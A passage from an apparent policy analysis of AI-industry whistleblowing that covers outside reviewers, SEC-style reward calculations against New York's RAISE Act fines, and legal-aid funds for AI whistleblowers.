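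Regular interviews by outside reviewers might help senior staff most. Suppose a reviewer speaks in confidence to every member of the safety team and every senior decision-maker twice a year, and asks them all the same questions. The company then couldn't identify who raised a problem by checking who had met the reviewer. If one person mentions a missing test result, the reviewer could request the records of ten tests, including that one, and find the omission without quoting anyone.

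The reviewer would need the right to see those records and to tell a regulator if the company did nothing. A regulator or an independent board committee should choose the reviewer, because one who depends on the company for their next contract might avoid difficult questions. Staff might still say nothing in the first few rounds, but hiding a problem when asked directly in person may be harder than never filing a report.

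### Rewards

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money collected in successful cases with sanctions above $1 million. A researcher at an AI company could qualify by reporting that the company had misled investors, but not by reporting only that a model was dangerous.

To offset the senior researcher's expected loss of $1.5 million at a 20% chance of success, the award would have to be $7.5 million. The next table shows the sanction needed to produce a large enough award:

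| Chance of an award | Award needed | Sanction needed at a 30% share | Sanction needed at a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $15m | $50m | $150m |
| 20% | $7.5m | $25m | $75m |
| 50% | $3m | $10m | $30m |

If the researcher had to wait four years for the award, the sanctions in the 20% row would rise to about $37 million and $110 million at the 10% discount rate used earlier. Paying a lawyer a share of the award would raise them further.

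New York's RAISE Act limits the fine for a first violation to $1 million. The act does not appear to offer rewards, but if it used the SEC's percentages, an award based on the maximum fine would be $100,000 to $300,000. At a 20% chance of success, the expected award would be $20,000 to $60,000, or at most 4% of the senior researcher's expected loss. Even the junior colleague would need a 47% chance of receiving $300,000 to cover their expected loss of about $140,000. The SEC pays awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million, so a law that copied this threshold would pay nothing for a first violation.

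Rewards could be smaller if the report were also confidential. If four people could have been the source and the expected loss is $375,000, a sanction of about $6 million to $19 million would allow a large enough reward at a 20% chance of success. Even that sanction is far above the maximum fine in New York, so Congress or a state would have to raise its fines before a reward based on them could influence many senior staff.

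Critics worry that rewards would attract poor tips. A regulator with only a few AI experts could spend much of its time on speculative reports, even though it would pay nothing for them. The False Claims Act study described earlier found no drop in the apparent quality of cases when expected rewards rose, but that law requires people to file a lawsuit, which takes much more effort than sending a tip.

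The same study did not find that rewards lead people to bypass their company, which could often fix a problem faster than a regulator. Three-quarters of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had gone to their company first. Delay may be a more serious concern with AI, because if the reward grows with the fine, someone who spots a small violation has a reason to wait until it becomes a large one. A law could reduce the award when a whistleblower delays without explanation. It could also treat the date of an internal report as the date of the tip, so that people who tell their company first don't lose their place in line for an award.

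The hardest objection to answer is that a reward set as a share of the fine pays nothing when there is no fine. That would exclude a researcher who warns about a lawful but dangerous release, and one whose early warning lets the company fix a problem before breaking the law. These may be the most valuable reports. A government could pay fixed awards for them from public money, but an official would have to judge how much harm a warning had prevented, and the company would probably dispute that judgment.

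### Legal aid

Retaliation cases commonly cost $20,000 to $200,000 in legal fees, according to AIWI. AIWI lists three organisations that offer grants to AI whistleblowers and provide free legal advice or help people find it:

| What it can pay for | LASST | Psst.org | The Signals Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside lawyers | Yes | To a limited extent | Yes |
| Other costs of a legal case | Yes | Yes | Yes |
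| Living expenses during the case | No | Yes | Yes, but not long-term |
| Mental health, security and career support | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cases outside the United States | No | Yes | Yes |

LASST focuses on AI safety. Its fund is open to current and former employees, contractors and other insiders, as well as supporters such as journalists and relatives, according to AIWI's *LASST*. An outside evaluator could therefore get help even though SB 53 would not protect them.

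None of the three offers to replace lost equity, and even $200,000 in legal fees is small compared with the senior researcher's $3.0 million loss. Financially, they may help most by improving the researcher's chance of winning, because someone who can afford to continue the case doesn't have to accept a poor settlement. In the earlier model, a better chance of winning is worth much more to senior staff if the award covers equity as well as salary.

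Free legal advice may do more good before a report than after it. A lawyer can tell a researcher which officials the law allows them to contact and whether their equity agreement contains a forfeiture clause, and can warn them not to email test records to a personal account. The funds decide case by case whether to give a grant and how large it will be, so a researcher can't count on the money in advance. But all three funds offer consultations before a disclosure, and the first consultation can be anonymous.
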